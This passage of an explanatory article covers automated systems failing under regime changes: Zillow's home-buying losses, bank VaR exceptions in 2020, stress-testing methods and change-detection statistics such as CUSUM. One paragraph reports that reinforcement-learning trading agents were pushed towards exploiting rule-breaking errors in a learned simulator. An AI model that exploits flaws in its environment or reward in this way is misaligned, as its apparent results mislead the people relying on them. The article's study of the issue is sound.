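Buying homes at this scale was dangerous because the pricing errors were correlated. Zillow's *Form 10-K* gives a median error of 7.26% for the Zestimate, its public estimate of a home's current value, on homes not listed for sale. Forecasting a price months ahead is harder than estimating today's value, but if errors of this size were independent, they would nearly cancel out across 3,032 homes, and the average error would typically be about 0.2%. A swing of more than ten percentage points in the average result must come from something the homes had in common, such as slower price growth or a policy of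 bidding higher.

#### Who raised the offers?

The investors' lawsuit attributes much of the overpayment to managers. According to the investors' allegations, summarised in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), Zillow was behind its competitors and wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month, so it started a programme called Project Ketchup, in which managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's price. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. The investors' complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), also alleges that managers thought the algorithm's prices were too low for the market and were causing the company to miss its volume targets.

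If this is right, the overlays could have caused a loss even with perfect forecasts. An extra 7% on the purchase price would have used up roughly all of the second quarter's 5.76% return. No court has ruled on the allegations. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that Zillow's lawyers denied any fraud. *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit* (Corso, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to settle for $212.5 million, so a trial is unlikely to decide the matter.

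Zillow might overpay even without overlays, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, and only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to the company. Suppose the algorithm's valuations are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and the sellers who accept are the tenth with the most generous offers. Zillow would then overpay by almost 9% on the homes it bought. The true effect would be smaller because sellers don't know exactly what their homes are worth, but a model that is unbiased across all homes can still overvalue, on average, the ones the company buys.

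#### How the business ended

On 18 October 2021 Zillow confirmed that it would make no new home purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it closed the home-buying business and announced that it would cut about 25% of its staff. The closure came four months after the end of a quarter in which the business's results had been far outside the target.

The backlog was real, though the investors allege that Zillow contributed to it by paying contractors less. It also made forecasting harder, since a house that waits longer for repairs is exposed to price changes for longer. Zillow remained exposed even after it stopped, because it still had to complete purchases under contract. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on those purchases.

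That forecast was too pessimistic. Losses on homes in the fourth quarter were lower than expected, and RISMedia quotes Barton as saying in February 2022 that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected.

Bad forecasts caused only part of the $881 million pre-tax loss that Zillow reported for its Homes segment in 2021. The write-down made up 72% of the segment's third-quarter loss, and the rest included marketing, staff and interest costs. The segment had also lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, before the buying spree.

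Zillow's competitors had trouble at the same time. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* finds that the median markup between purchase and resale, across all companies that buy homes this way, fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter. This suggests that the market changed, but the figure isn't independent of Zillow's own results, because Zillow made more than a third of the purchases that quarter.

### Banks in March 2020

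Banks noticed their errors faster than Zillow did, because they compare each day's trading result with their VaR. A bank with an accurate 1% VaR should see two or three exceptions a year, meaning days when its loss exceeds the VaR. If volatility quadruples before the VaR adjusts, exceptions occur on about 28% of days, or about six times a month. Between mid-February and mid-March 2020, the VIX, an index of expected US share volatility based on option prices, rose more than fivefold. Exceptions then rose sharply at many banks, mainly because their VaR still reflected the earlier, lower volatility.

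Under the capital rules, a bank with too many exceptions must hold more capital against its trading. In March 2020 this rule risked raising requirements just when it was important for banks to keep trading. At the end of the month, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase temporarily. The European Central Bank reduced another part of the requirement in April, and the EU later allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in the model. That condition is hard to apply to a regime change, because a VaR based on 250 mostly calm days may be far too low even when the model works as designed.

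Evidence on models that did not fail is harder to find. In 2020 the Bank of England surveyed UK banks about the pandemic's effect on their machine-learning models, which they use for tasks such as assessing credit and detecting fraud. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about a third of the banks said their models' performance had suffered. It links this to large changes in economic conditions, such as higher unemployment and the suspension of mortgage payments.

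Most of the banks did not report harm, even in a shock this large. Some of their models may have kept working well, but the banks were assessing themselves, and it was too early to judge many of the credit models. Borrowers cannot miss payments that the bank has suspended, so errors in predicting defaults could stay hidden until the suspension ended.

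## Testing a system against conditions missing from its data

Developers can look for these failures before launch, even when their data contain few crises. They can count the crises, leave them out of the training data one at a time, enlarge the movements in calm data, search for the smallest shock that does unacceptable damage, and simulate changes of regime. Systems built on language models need extra care because the model may have learned about the test crisis during training.

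### Count crises, not days

Ten years of daily prices provide about 2,500 observations, but when regimes last for months, most days add little to what the day before already showed. Poudel gives a lower bound on how much independent information such data contain. The method cuts n days into blocks long enough to be nearly independent of each other and treats the number of blocks as the sample size:

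effective sample size ≥ n × g / (ln(n × C) + 2)

Here g is the sum of the two daily chances of leaving a state, and C is one divided by the long-run share of days spent in the rarer state. In the example market, g is 0.022 and C is 11. For 2,500 days, the bound is 55 / 12.2, or about 4.5. Each block is 465 days, so only five fit in that period.

The example market also has about 4.5 turbulent spells in 2,500 days, because a calm spell and a turbulent one together last 550 days on average. So the ten years of data are worth about as many observations as they contain turbulent spells. The match is a coincidence, but it makes the result easy to remember.

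The bound is conservative, and for some purposes the data carry more information than it suggests. If the developer only wants to estimate the share of turbulent days, 2,500 days from this market carry as much information as about 28 independent days. For a true share of 9%, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points. Poudel's formula guarantees only that the estimate is within 64 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. The calculation also needs the chances of switching between regimes, which the developer has to estimate from the same few crises.

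With only a few crises to test on, a developer can easily pick a system that was merely lucky. Suppose a useless system has an even chance of making money in any one crisis. One in sixteen such systems will make money in four crises out of four, so a developer who tries 100 of them should expect about six perfect records.

### Leave out one crisis at a time

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer splits the data at random into, say, ten parts, and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. This works badly for daily data with regimes. Each time, about 45 days of a 50-day turbulent spell end up in the training data, so the developer tests the model on a crisis it has already learned from.

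To test a system on a crisis it wasn't fitted to, the developer should remove the whole crisis from the data, refit the system to the rest and measure its loss on the removed crisis, then do the same for each of the other crises. Refitting has to include choices made by hand, such as loss limits and the list of inputs. If a developer chose a loss limit after looking at 2008, the system's result in 2008 is not a fair test. The developer should also drop some days on either side of the crisis, because a 20-day volatility calculated just after it still includes returns from the crisis. It's best to report each loss separately, because an average over four crises can hide a loss large enough to close a fund.

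Somebody has to decide when each crisis began and ended. Poudel labeled the days using a two-state model of returns and 20-day volatility, and a classifier could then tell crisis days from calm ones with about 96% accuracy. The classifier's inputs also included volatility, which makes this result less impressive. The labels also rely on hindsight, but this does no harm if they are used only to cut a crisis out of the data and the system never receives them as an input.

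A system tested this way may learn from data from after the missing crisis, which would not have existed at the time. Training only on earlier years is more realistic, but then the system has no earlier crisis to learn from when tested on the first, and only one when tested on the second. The two tests measure different things, and with so few crises it seems worth running both.

Surviving every crisis in a test is weak evidence that a system is reliable if the test includes only a few. A system that fails in 53% of crises still has about a 5% chance of surviving four in a row, so four survivals can't rule out a failure rate that high. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 crises without a failure, or about 130 years of data from the example market. Even then, the calculation holds only if the next crisis resembles the earlier ones.

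### Rescale volatility and correlation

Data from calm markets are plentiful, and a developer can make them more turbulent. Multiplying each day's deviation from the average return by two doubles volatility. To raise the correlation between shares, the developer can split each share's return into a market-wide part and a part of its own, then magnify only the market-wide part. Multiplying that part by 3.7, for instance, raises a correlation of 0.1 to 0.6.

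The developer should then rerun the whole system, including its position sizes, loss limits and borrowing, because a test of the forecasts alone would not show how these affect trading when volatility rises. Suppose that a fund with a leverage of 4 in the example market sells half its holdings after any day on which it loses more than 10% of its capital. At a volatility of 1%, a fund at full size reaches that limit about once in 160 days. At 2%, it does so about once in nine or ten days, and each time it must sell after a fall and pay trading costs.

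The rise in volatility should start partway through the test. If volatility were high from the start, a forecaster that standardises its inputs, such as Chronos-2, would rescale them to their usual range, and a system built on it would pass too easily.

*Optimal Control of the Ethena Yield-Bearing Stablecoin* (2026) tests a control policy for Ethena, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to hold a steady value). The researchers calculated the policy for calm conditions, then ran it unchanged on 10,000 simulated paths at the original volatility and at two and three times that level. The mean and median outcomes stayed positive at every level, while the probability of a loss grew with volatility. But the simulated series always returned to its average at the same speed as in calm conditions, and the policy's stability depends on that speed, not on volatility. The test therefore could not show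 what happens if prices stop returning to their average, which might be the greater danger.

In these tests, averages can also hide larger losses. Zhang (2025), in *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, trained trading agents in a simulated options market, then quadrupled the long-run variance and doubled the current volatility without changing the agents. The basic agent's average profit per step rose slightly, from −0.0022 to 0.0016, but the threshold for its worst 5% of steps fell from −0.0228 to −0.0369.

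Zhang also included a strategy that never trades, which earned 0.0191 per step before the shock and 0.0193 after it, and its bad days hardly changed. Even a strategy that traded at random earned about 0.01 in both cases. Every test should include simple comparisons like these, because without them readers might have mistaken the agent's result for resilience. Since doing nothing was profitable, the size of the profits is weak evidence about real markets. Zhang also trained each agent only once, so another run might have given different results.

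Rescaling data from a calm market makes the price moves larger but leaves the market's other features unchanged. A signal that predicted direction in the original data predicts it equally well in the rescaled data, and trading costs stay at calm-market levels unless the developer raises them separately.

### Search for the smallest damaging shock

In an ordinary stress test, someone chooses a shock and calculates the loss. Reverse stress testing starts with a loss that the system's owner could not accept and looks for the smallest shock that would cause it. This is useful when nobody knows how bad the next crisis will be, because the owner can judge whether the shock is too small without predicting the crisis.

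The fund with a leverage of 4 earns an average of 0.04% a day on its holdings. Suppose its owners will accept at most a 5% chance of ending a 50-day period with less than half their capital. At a daily volatility of 1%, the chance is about 0.5%. It reaches 5% when volatility rises to just under 1.5%, well below the example market's turbulent level of 2%. With a leverage of 2, the chance reaches 5% at a volatility of about 2.8%.

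The fund can reach the same point without any single share becoming more volatile. If its 1% volatility comes from 50 shares with a correlation of 0.1, a rise in the correlation to about 0.24 is enough, and few people would call that a crisis. Smaller rises in share volatility and correlation together would also be enough, so the search should cover combinations of shocks as well as single shocks.

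For a system that changes its positions as conditions change, there is usually no formula for the breaking point, and the developer has to find it by rerunning the system under many different shocks. The method also works outside finance. A hospital could start with the number of alerts its nurses can answer in a shift and work out how many more very ill patients would push alerts above that number. Poudel suggests testing a model under hypothetical chances of entering a crisis. A developer can reverse this test by starting with the largest tolerable error and working out what chance of crisis would produce it. In the earlier example of a changing regime mix, if the owner can tolerate an average error of 20%, the model's breaking point is a turbulent share of 40%.

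Searching for the smallest shock that makes a system fail requires comparing different kinds of shock, and there is no natural way to say whether a doubling of volatility is bigger than a jump in correlation from 0.1 to 0.6. Ranking shocks by probability would solve this, but the only evidence on the probability of large shocks comes from the same handful of crises. The search also covers only the types of shock that someone thought to include.

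### Train and test on simulated regimes

A simulator can produce as many regime changes as a developer wants. Moret and Lillo (2026) used one to train market makers in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*. Market makers are traders that continuously offer to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices. They lose money if they accumulate a large holding just before the price moves against them.

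In the simulator, buy and sell orders arrive at random. One agent trained on balanced flow, in which each market order was equally likely to be a purchase or a sale. Another trained on regimes that lasted about 60 market orders on average, with the probability of a purchase ranging from 20% to 80%. These regimes differ in the balance of buying and selling, but the design would also suit regimes that differ in volatility. Moret and Lillo then ran 100 simulations of 100,000 events each. The table gives profits as a percentage of the first agent's average profit in balanced flow.

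| Agent's training | Test conditions | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced flow | Balanced flow | 100% | 10% |
| Balanced flow | Regimes | −39% | 34% |
| Regimes | Regimes | 37% | 11% |

The first agent kept hitting its limit of eight units held or owed, while the second rarely did. Regimes cut the first agent's average profit by 139 percentage points. The second agent recovered 76 of those points, a little over half, but still made little more than a third of what the first had made in balanced flow.

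The improvement can't be attributed to training on regimes alone. The second agent also had two extra inputs, an estimate of the current imbalance between buyers and sellers and a measure of how exposed its own offers were. It trained for twice as many episodes and gave more weight to later rewards. Moret and Lillo tested the new training and the new inputs only in combination. A much simpler change also helped. When an agent was trained on balanced flow with a heavier penalty for large holdings, its performance declined less as regimes grew longer, although its profits still fell.

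The second agent stayed profitable on average when regimes were up to four times longer or shorter than in training. Its profit fell by 6.1% from its usual result under regimes when the typical length varied at random, and by 15.8% when one-sided trading also tended to continue in the same direction. In all these tests, however, the probability of a purchase stayed between 20% and 80%, as in training.

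Moret and Lillo then combined simulation with a search for bad scenarios. They kept a pool of 256 scenarios, retrained the agent more often on those where it did worst, and regularly replaced the easiest tenth. Average profit rose by about 14% in one stress test and 17% in the other, and the spread of results shrank by about a quarter. Part of the gain came from extra training. The gains over an agent given the same amount of extra training on random scenarios were 9.4% and 7.0%, based on a single training run. The tests used the same two kinds of scenario as the retraining, so they don't show whether the agent would cope with a third kind.

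#### The cost in calm conditions

A system prepared for turbulence usually earns less in calm. Moret and Lillo plot the second agent's profit in balanced flow but give no figure for it. For the leveraged fund, the loss depends on the mix of regimes in the simulator. At a leverage of 4, the best for calm, the fund grows by 0.08% a day in calm conditions. At 3.1, the best fixed leverage for the example market's true mix, that growth falls only to 0.076%. If half the simulated days are turbulent, the system will choose a leverage of 1.6, and growth in calm will fall to 0.051%, a loss of more than a third. Filling a simulator with crises therefore gives up much of the growth in calm, unless the system can tell the regimes apart and act differently in each.

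#### How far to trust a simulator

Moret and Lillo's simulated traders send orders at random and never react strategically to the market maker. The profits also exclude fees and the cost of selling off the final holding. The ranking of the agents is probably more reliable than the size of their profits. Simulating many agents that react to each other can remove the first limitation, but it requires more assumptions.

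Simulators that a neural network has learned from data can also contain errors that agents may learn to exploit. Zhang generated option prices that obeyed the rules against risk-free profit, then trained a network to imitate them. The imitation sometimes broke the rules, so an agent could in principle earn profits that no real market would offer. Zhang proves that, under certain assumptions, training pushes agents towards such profits. The experiment supports this only partly. The trained agents spent more time in rule-breaking states than the simple strategies did, but they lost money on average in normal conditions, so they can't have been exploiting the errors very well. Penalising the agents for rule-breaking states led to fewer of those states in several runs, but larger losses. If a system does well in a learned simulator, the developer should check the result against real data or a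 simulator built in a different way.

### Grade decisions by volatility level

A profit or a forecast error doesn't show which step of a system went wrong. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*, Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026) evaluated the steps of their system, which forecasts the prices of 20 US shares. The system first classifies the market as normal or abnormal, then blends two models' forecasts accordingly, and adjusts its own settings as it runs. Three language models read five-day records of these decisions and scored them from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

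The researchers sorted 200 records from 2011 to 2016 by VIX level. These are the average scores from one of the judges, GPT 5.4, for three of the qualities.

| Quality | Low volatility | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the regime | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Adapting its settings | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Matching risk to conditions | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The system still recognised turbulence fairly well but did too little in response. Most of the decline is not visible in the average score for matching risk to conditions, which was about 2.8 over all 200 records. Any developer can sort results by volatility with almost no effort, using ordinary measures such as profit, whether or not a language model is involved.

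There is some evidence that the scores reflect the quality of the decisions. When the researchers deliberately corrupted one type of decision, the score for that type fell by 1.6 to 2.4 points and the others fell by about 0.3 on average. This shows that the judges can spot gross faults, such as settings frozen for a whole week, but it is weaker evidence that they can assess ordinary decisions. The judges agreed least on whether risk was matched to conditions, because the right answer depends on how much risk one is willing to take. That score matters most in a crisis. Al Ridhawi and colleagues did not compare the scores with those of human experts.

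The overall score also has a reported rank correlation of 0.72 with the system's return relative to its risk over the next 20 days. Volatility alone could explain some of this correlation if turbulent weeks lead to both low scores and poor returns. The system also supposedly predicts the direction of the next day's price correctly 71% of the time, which is so high for large US shares that one should rule out a leak of later information into its inputs before trusting this figure.

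### What a short live test can't establish

A live test needs no simulator and avoids hindsight, but it covers only the conditions that occur during the test. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a series of four contests run by the start-up Nof1, each with different instructions. In each contest, eight leading language models received $10,000 apiece to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money.

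The 32 tests are not independent, because all the models in a contest traded similar shares in the same two weeks. The results cover at most four stretches of market, or one if the contests ran side by side. The losses are large enough to suggest that something was wrong with these set-ups, and Bloomberg reports that the models traded too often. Under identical instructions, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. But the contests can't establish how any of the models would behave in a crisis. In the example market, a two-week test (ten trading days) that starts in calm has about a 98% chance of containing no turbulence.

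Two weeks is also too short to recognise a good trader. An investment with an average daily return of 0.04% and a daily volatility of 1% still loses money in about 45% of ten-day periods. It would take about 2,500 days for its average return to be two standard errors above zero. One profitable trader in a group is even weaker evidence of skill, because if eight useless traders each have an independent even chance of a profit, at least one will make money more than 99% of the time. Bloomberg cites a blog that followed 11 such arenas and found that at least one model made money in every arena, but the median model did so in only two.

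### Language models may remember the crisis

A language model tested on past crises may already have read how they ended. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* by giving Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". With no headline or price to go on, it gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares at one point more than quadrupled after news of a government loan.

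The model's training data end in December 2023. The average probability it gave to "up" or "down", rather than "unknown", was well above zero for earlier years and fell almost to zero for 2024. These answers alone also predicted returns in the earlier years, which is hard to explain except by memory.

Gao and colleagues then added news headlines, as a researcher testing a trading strategy would. When the recall measure was one standard deviation higher, the model's reading of the headline predicted the next day's return about 32% more strongly. Memory could explain this, but important news also tends to get more coverage and move prices further, which could produce the same pattern. The extra predictive power disappeared in 2024, as it would if memory were the cause. However, the recall measure was close to zero for almost every share that year, so there was little variation to test.

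Hiding the names and dates helps only partly. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which neither masking nor an instruction to ignore later events stopped models from recalling past values. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a proof by Glasserman and Lin that a test on outcomes a model has memorised can't show whether the model can forecast. The recall measure can show that a test is contaminated, but not how well the model would have done without its memory.

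In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) try to weaken the influence of memorised outcomes while the model is answering. They ranked eleven models by their results in periods covered by the training data and again in later periods. Their method raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.779 to 0.846. The improvement is modest for only eleven models, and it does not show whether the method works in crises in particular.

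The problem is probably worst for crises, because people write so much about them. It also prevents developers from leaving out one crisis at a time, since they can't remove March 2020 from a model that someone else has trained. Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a given date, which solves the problem but is expensive. Developers can also test on data from after the training cutoff, but these may contain no crisis. In the example market, a year that starts calm has about a 61% chance of staying calm throughout. Simulated crises are therefore more useful for testing language models than for testing most other systems, since their outcomes cannot be in the training data.

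## Detecting that conditions have changed

No test before launch can cover every possible change, so the owner of an automated system also needs a way to detect changes during operation. A detector is software that receives one new observation at a time and either raises an alarm or waits for the next. Statisticians call this online detection, as opposed to offline detection, which looks for changes in a complete record.

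Two averages describe how well a detector works. The false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, their history of the field, that improving one usually worsens the other. Both averages are needed because a useless detector can do perfectly on one of them, either by raising an alarm every day to avoid delay or by never raising one to avoid false alarms.

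In the example market, calm spells last 500 days on average. A false-alarm interval of 2,500 days therefore means about one false alarm for every five real changes, which many owners would accept.

### The cumulative-sum test

The oldest rule comes from factories. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. In the example market, a limit of 3.54% in either direction gives one false alarm in 2,500 calm days. Once volatility has doubled, about one day in 13 exceeds the limit, so the delay averages 13 days. The rule considers only the latest day, so four moves of 3% in one week would not set off an alarm, even though they would be strong evidence of turbulence.

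In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive days. His cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has three steps.

It begins by giving each day a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that day's return is in turbulence than in calm. Take a return of x per cent. Its probability density in calm is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and in turbulence, where the curve is twice as wide and half as high, to ½ exp(−x²/8). Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives

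z = 3x²/8 − ln 2

A day with no price move scores −0.69. A move of 1.36% scores zero because it is equally likely in both states, and a move of 3% scores 2.68 because it is almost 15 times as likely in turbulence.

The test then adds the scores but never lets the total go below zero:

W today = max(0, W yesterday + z)

Without this reset, a long calm period would greatly delay detection. The score averages −0.318 on a calm day, so the sum would be about −159 after 500 calm days, and it would take about 200 turbulent days just to return to zero.

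Finally, the test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, here 7.82. In the following example, turbulence begins on day 4.

| Day | Return | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.6% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.3% | −0.66 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.4% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| 6 | −0.9% | −0.39 | 3.99 |
| 7 | −3.5% | 3.90 | 7.89 (alarm) |

These returns are larger than is typical even for turbulence, so this alarm comes sooner than average.

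The threshold of 7.82 is the natural logarithm of γ = 2,500. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test every morning, each adding up scores without any reset, and raising an alarm on the day the first of them reaches the threshold. If the market stays calm, the chance that any one test ever reaches ln γ is at most 1/γ. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the first alarm from such a series of tests then takes at least γ days on average.

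### The least possible delay

Lorden also found how fast any detector can be. If the false-alarm interval must be at least γ, the least possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D, where D = the average of ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) after the change

Here f₀ is the density of the observations before the change and f₁ the density after it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which measures how much evidence of the change an average observation gives. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the evidence required divided by the evidence that arrives per observation. It applies the formula to false statements by language models and estimates D at about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). With a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay would be about 1.3 tokens.

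The delay in Lorden's result is a worst case, in which the change comes when the earlier data have brought the detector no closer to an alarm. He showed that CUSUM achieves the minimum delay as the false-alarm interval grows long. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by this measure for any false-alarm interval, if the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

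For a rise in volatility from σ₀ to σ₁, with bell curves and an unchanged average,

D = ln(σ₀/σ₁) + σ₁²/(2σ₀²) − ½

When volatility doubles, this is −0.693 + 2 − 0.5, or 0.807 per day. Dividing 7.82 by 0.807 gives a delay of about 10 days. The delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, so making that interval ten times longer adds just under three days.

The formula ignores that the sum usually jumps well past the threshold on the last day. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes how to correct for this overshoot. With the correction, a threshold of about 5.2 is enough for a false-alarm interval of 2,500 days, and the average delay is about nine days. Even that is slow, because although turbulent spells last 50 days on average, about one in six ends within nine.

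The return to calm takes longer to detect. When volatility halves, D is only 0.318, and the same formula gives 25 days. Turbulent markets also have many quiet days, so one quiet day is weak evidence of calm, whereas a single large move is strong evidence of turbulence.

### Volatility and average returns

A trading strategy can also stop working while volatility stays the same. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, with both usually measured per year. A ratio of 1 sustained over many years is good. With 252 trading days in a year, that ratio means the average daily excess return is only about 6% of the daily standard deviation (1/√252).

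If the average return of such a strategy falls to zero, D is 1/504. For a change in the average, D is half the square of the change measured in standard deviations.

| Change | D per day | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility doubles | 0.807 | 10 days |
| Volatility halves | 0.318 | 25 days |
| Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0 | 0.002 | 3,943 days |

The last delay is almost 16 years, which can't be right because it is longer than the false-alarm interval of 2,500 days, or about ten years. The approximation fails here because it is accurate only if a real change would produce much more evidence over the false-alarm interval than the threshold requires. In this case, the evidence would total only about 5 on average over 2,500 days.

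A more exact calculation for small changes gives a delay of about 600 trading days, or nearly two and a half years. Over that period, a strategy that still works has roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, so an alarm is weak evidence that the strategy has failed. Lengthening the false-alarm interval to 25,000 days makes an alarm more convincing but raises the delay to about six years. Veeravalli and Banerjee show the same difficulty in a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change can't be seen on a chart of the data, and their detector takes about 500 observations to find it.

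More frequent data speed up the detection of a change in volatility, but not of a change in the average return. If a trading day has seven independent hourly returns, each provides as much evidence of a doubling in volatility as a daily return, and the delay falls to about two days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because volatility also varies with the time of day. For a change in the average return, each hourly return provides a seventh as much evidence as a daily one, so the total per day is the same.

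An owner can therefore expect to learn of a jump in volatility within days, but may trade for years without learning that a strategy has lost its advantage. If volatility also doubles, the lost advantage is even harder to detect, because each day's return provides only a quarter as much evidence about the average return. This is a reason to respond to a jump in volatility without waiting for proof that profits have gone, and to monitor a model's errors, which can provide more information than its profits.

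### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM requires the user to specify in advance what the new conditions look like. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) avoids this by estimating the run length, which is the time since the last change. Each day the run length either grows by one or drops to zero.

The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when a new return arrives. For a run length of 30 days, it estimates volatility from the last 30 returns and calculates how likely today's return was under that estimate. It then multiplies the old probability by this likelihood. If the chance of a change is h per day, a share of 1 − h of the result goes to a run length of 31 days, and a share of h goes to a run length of zero. After doing this for all run lengths, it rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

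Suppose volatility doubles after the market has been calm for 250 days. At first, nearly all the probability is on a run of about 250 days. After several large moves, the latest returns are very unlikely under the 250-day estimate but fit estimates from the last few days well, so the probability shifts to short runs. A forecast that averages over run lengths then relies mainly on recent data. This partly solves the problem of the bank with a 250-day window, although the new estimate is noisy at first.

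When h is constant, the probability that the run length is zero is h whatever the data. An alarm therefore has to use another quantity, such as the probability that the last change came within the past ten days.

The user must still choose h and a range of plausible volatilities for a new run. The method also assumes that observations between changes are independent and come from one distribution (*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals*, 2023). Volatility clustering within a regime breaks that assumption and can cause false detections.

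### The Markov-switching filter

If regimes recur, a detector can use what earlier periods in each regime looked like. Hamilton's 1989 paper on the two-state model includes a procedure, now known as the Hamilton filter, for estimating the probability of each state. Each day, the filter predicts these probabilities using the chances of switching between states, then corrects them using the new return.

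Suppose that after a quiet period in the example market the filter gives a 2% probability of turbulence. Before the market opens, the probability for the new day is

0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.0216

The first term covers turbulence that continues, and the second a switch from calm. The market then falls by 3%, which is 14.6 times as likely in turbulence. The updated probability is

0.0216 × 14.6 / (0.0216 × 14.6 + 0.9784) = 0.24

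One large fall has raised the probability from 2% to 24%. If the next day's move is only 0.5%, the probability drops to about 15%. If the market instead moves by 2% a day, up or down, the probability rises to 41% on the second day, 61% on the third and 93% on the sixth.

CUSUM uses the same likelihood ratio. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an older version of this calculation, by Albert Shiryaev, in which the change happens once and never reverses. Shiryaev proved that if the change has the same chance of arriving each day, raising an alarm when the probability that it has happened passes a threshold gives the smallest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. The result assumes that the daily chance of a change and both distributions are known.

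### Why detection looks better in hindsight

The 24% in the example is a filtered probability, because it uses only data up to the day of the 3% fall. A researcher who studies the episode later can also calculate a smoothed probability, which also uses the data that came afterwards. If ten days with moves of 2% follow the fall, the smoothed probability that the market was already turbulent on the day of the fall is about 99%.

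Both figures are correct, but the smoothed probabilities use later data. A chart of them shows turbulence beginning on the day of the fall, while anyone using the filter at the time would have waited until the third day for the probability to pass 50%. A trading test that uses smoothed probabilities would let the system sell on the first day because of price moves that had not yet happened.

Filtered probabilities can contain hindsight too. If a researcher estimates the two volatilities and the switching probabilities from the whole sample, the filter for 2007 uses information from 2008. In a fair test, the researcher re-estimates these parameters over time, using only earlier returns.

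### Unknown new conditions

Volatility in the next crisis may not be exactly 2%, the level the CUSUM test was designed for. If it rises to 3%, the test still works well, with a delay of about three days. If it rises only to 1.5%, the formula gives a delay of about 52 days, compared with 36 for a test designed for that level. Below 1.36%, the sum falls on an average day even after the change, so an alarm may take a very long time.

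Lorden's solution was to calculate the sum for every plausible new distribution and use the largest. For a broad class of distributions, this generalised likelihood-ratio test is as fast as a test designed for the actual new distribution, in the limit of very long intervals between false alarms. At ordinary intervals it is somewhat slower, because it considers so many possibilities. It also has to keep old observations, because there is generally no simple way to update the largest sum each day. The statistician Tze Leung Lai later showed that a limited window of past data can be enough.

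Another approach is to design the test for the least favourable change in a chosen range. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this can work much better than Lorden's test when the false-alarm interval is moderate, and it is easier to compute. For volatility, that would mean choosing the smallest rise worth detecting and accepting a slightly slower response to larger ones.

### Extreme days that imitate a change

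Real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, which is a serious problem for a score that grows with the square of the return. In the test above, a single move of 4.8% sets off an alarm. If calm returns follow a bell curve with a volatility of 1%, a move at least that large happens about once in half a million days. If they instead follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard choice for data with many extremes, it happens about once in 400 days. False alarms then come less than 400 days apart on average, not 2,500.

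Using the t distribution in the score fixes much of this. A 5% move then scores 2.3 instead of 8.7, and no move can score more than 2.8, so the test needs at least three days of evidence to reach the threshold of 7.82. This makes the test slower, but a single bad day can no longer signal a new regime. For a similar reason, *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the run-length method to allow for outliers in satellite data.

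Developers can also set the threshold by simulation instead of by formula. The software package *gridcp* (2026) does this for a chosen false-alarm interval and includes methods for users who have no model of normal conditions. Such methods still depend on how much calm data is available. Ten years of daily returns cover only about one false-alarm interval of 2,500 days and may contain few of the extreme days that matter most.

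A temporary rise in volatility is harder to distinguish from a regime change than a single extreme day is. *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (2026) models volatility as fluctuating around a long-run level that may itself rise. The detector then has to determine whether volatility is likely to fall back by itself, which a simple volatility alarm doesn't do. The distinction may not matter much to an owner who only wants to limit losses over the next few days.

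### Many series at once

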